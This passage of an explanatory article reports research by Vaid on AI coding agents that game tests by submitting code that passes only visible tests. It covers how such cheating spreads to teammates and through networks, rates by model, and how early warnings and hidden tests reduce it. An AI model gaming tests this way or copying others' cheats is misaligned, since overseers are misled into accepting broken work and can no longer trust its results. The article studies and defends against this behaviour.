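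This probably happened because the record contained working code. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns how to pass the test, whereas a factory manager who reads about a fine for a missing blade guard doesn't learn a new way to save money. A company that catches an agent cheating should therefore probably remove the code from anywhere other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether that stops the spread.

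The agents also cheated before seeing others cheat. In teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. He traced this to one sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without it. An inspector who checks only the model would miss such a sentence, because a deployer can add it to its own instructions.

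Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

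Cheating that spreads within a team creates the same sampling problem as a shared model. If the correlation within a team is 0.5, examining 50 agents from one team gives about as much information as examining two independent cases. Testing each agent by itself could be even more misleading, because it would show a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheats 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted.

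Early warnings prevented most cheating. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An inspector who finds a cheat months later will probably be too late to stop other agents from copying it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

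The choice of model also mattered. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But in another study that Vaid cites, the older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The two studies used different settings, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

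Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so it is still unknown how often agents start cheating in ordinary company work. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. These results suggest that a company could reduce cheating by replacing all its agents with fresh copies between tasks, which no factory can do with its workers, as long as it doesn't also give the new agents the old code.
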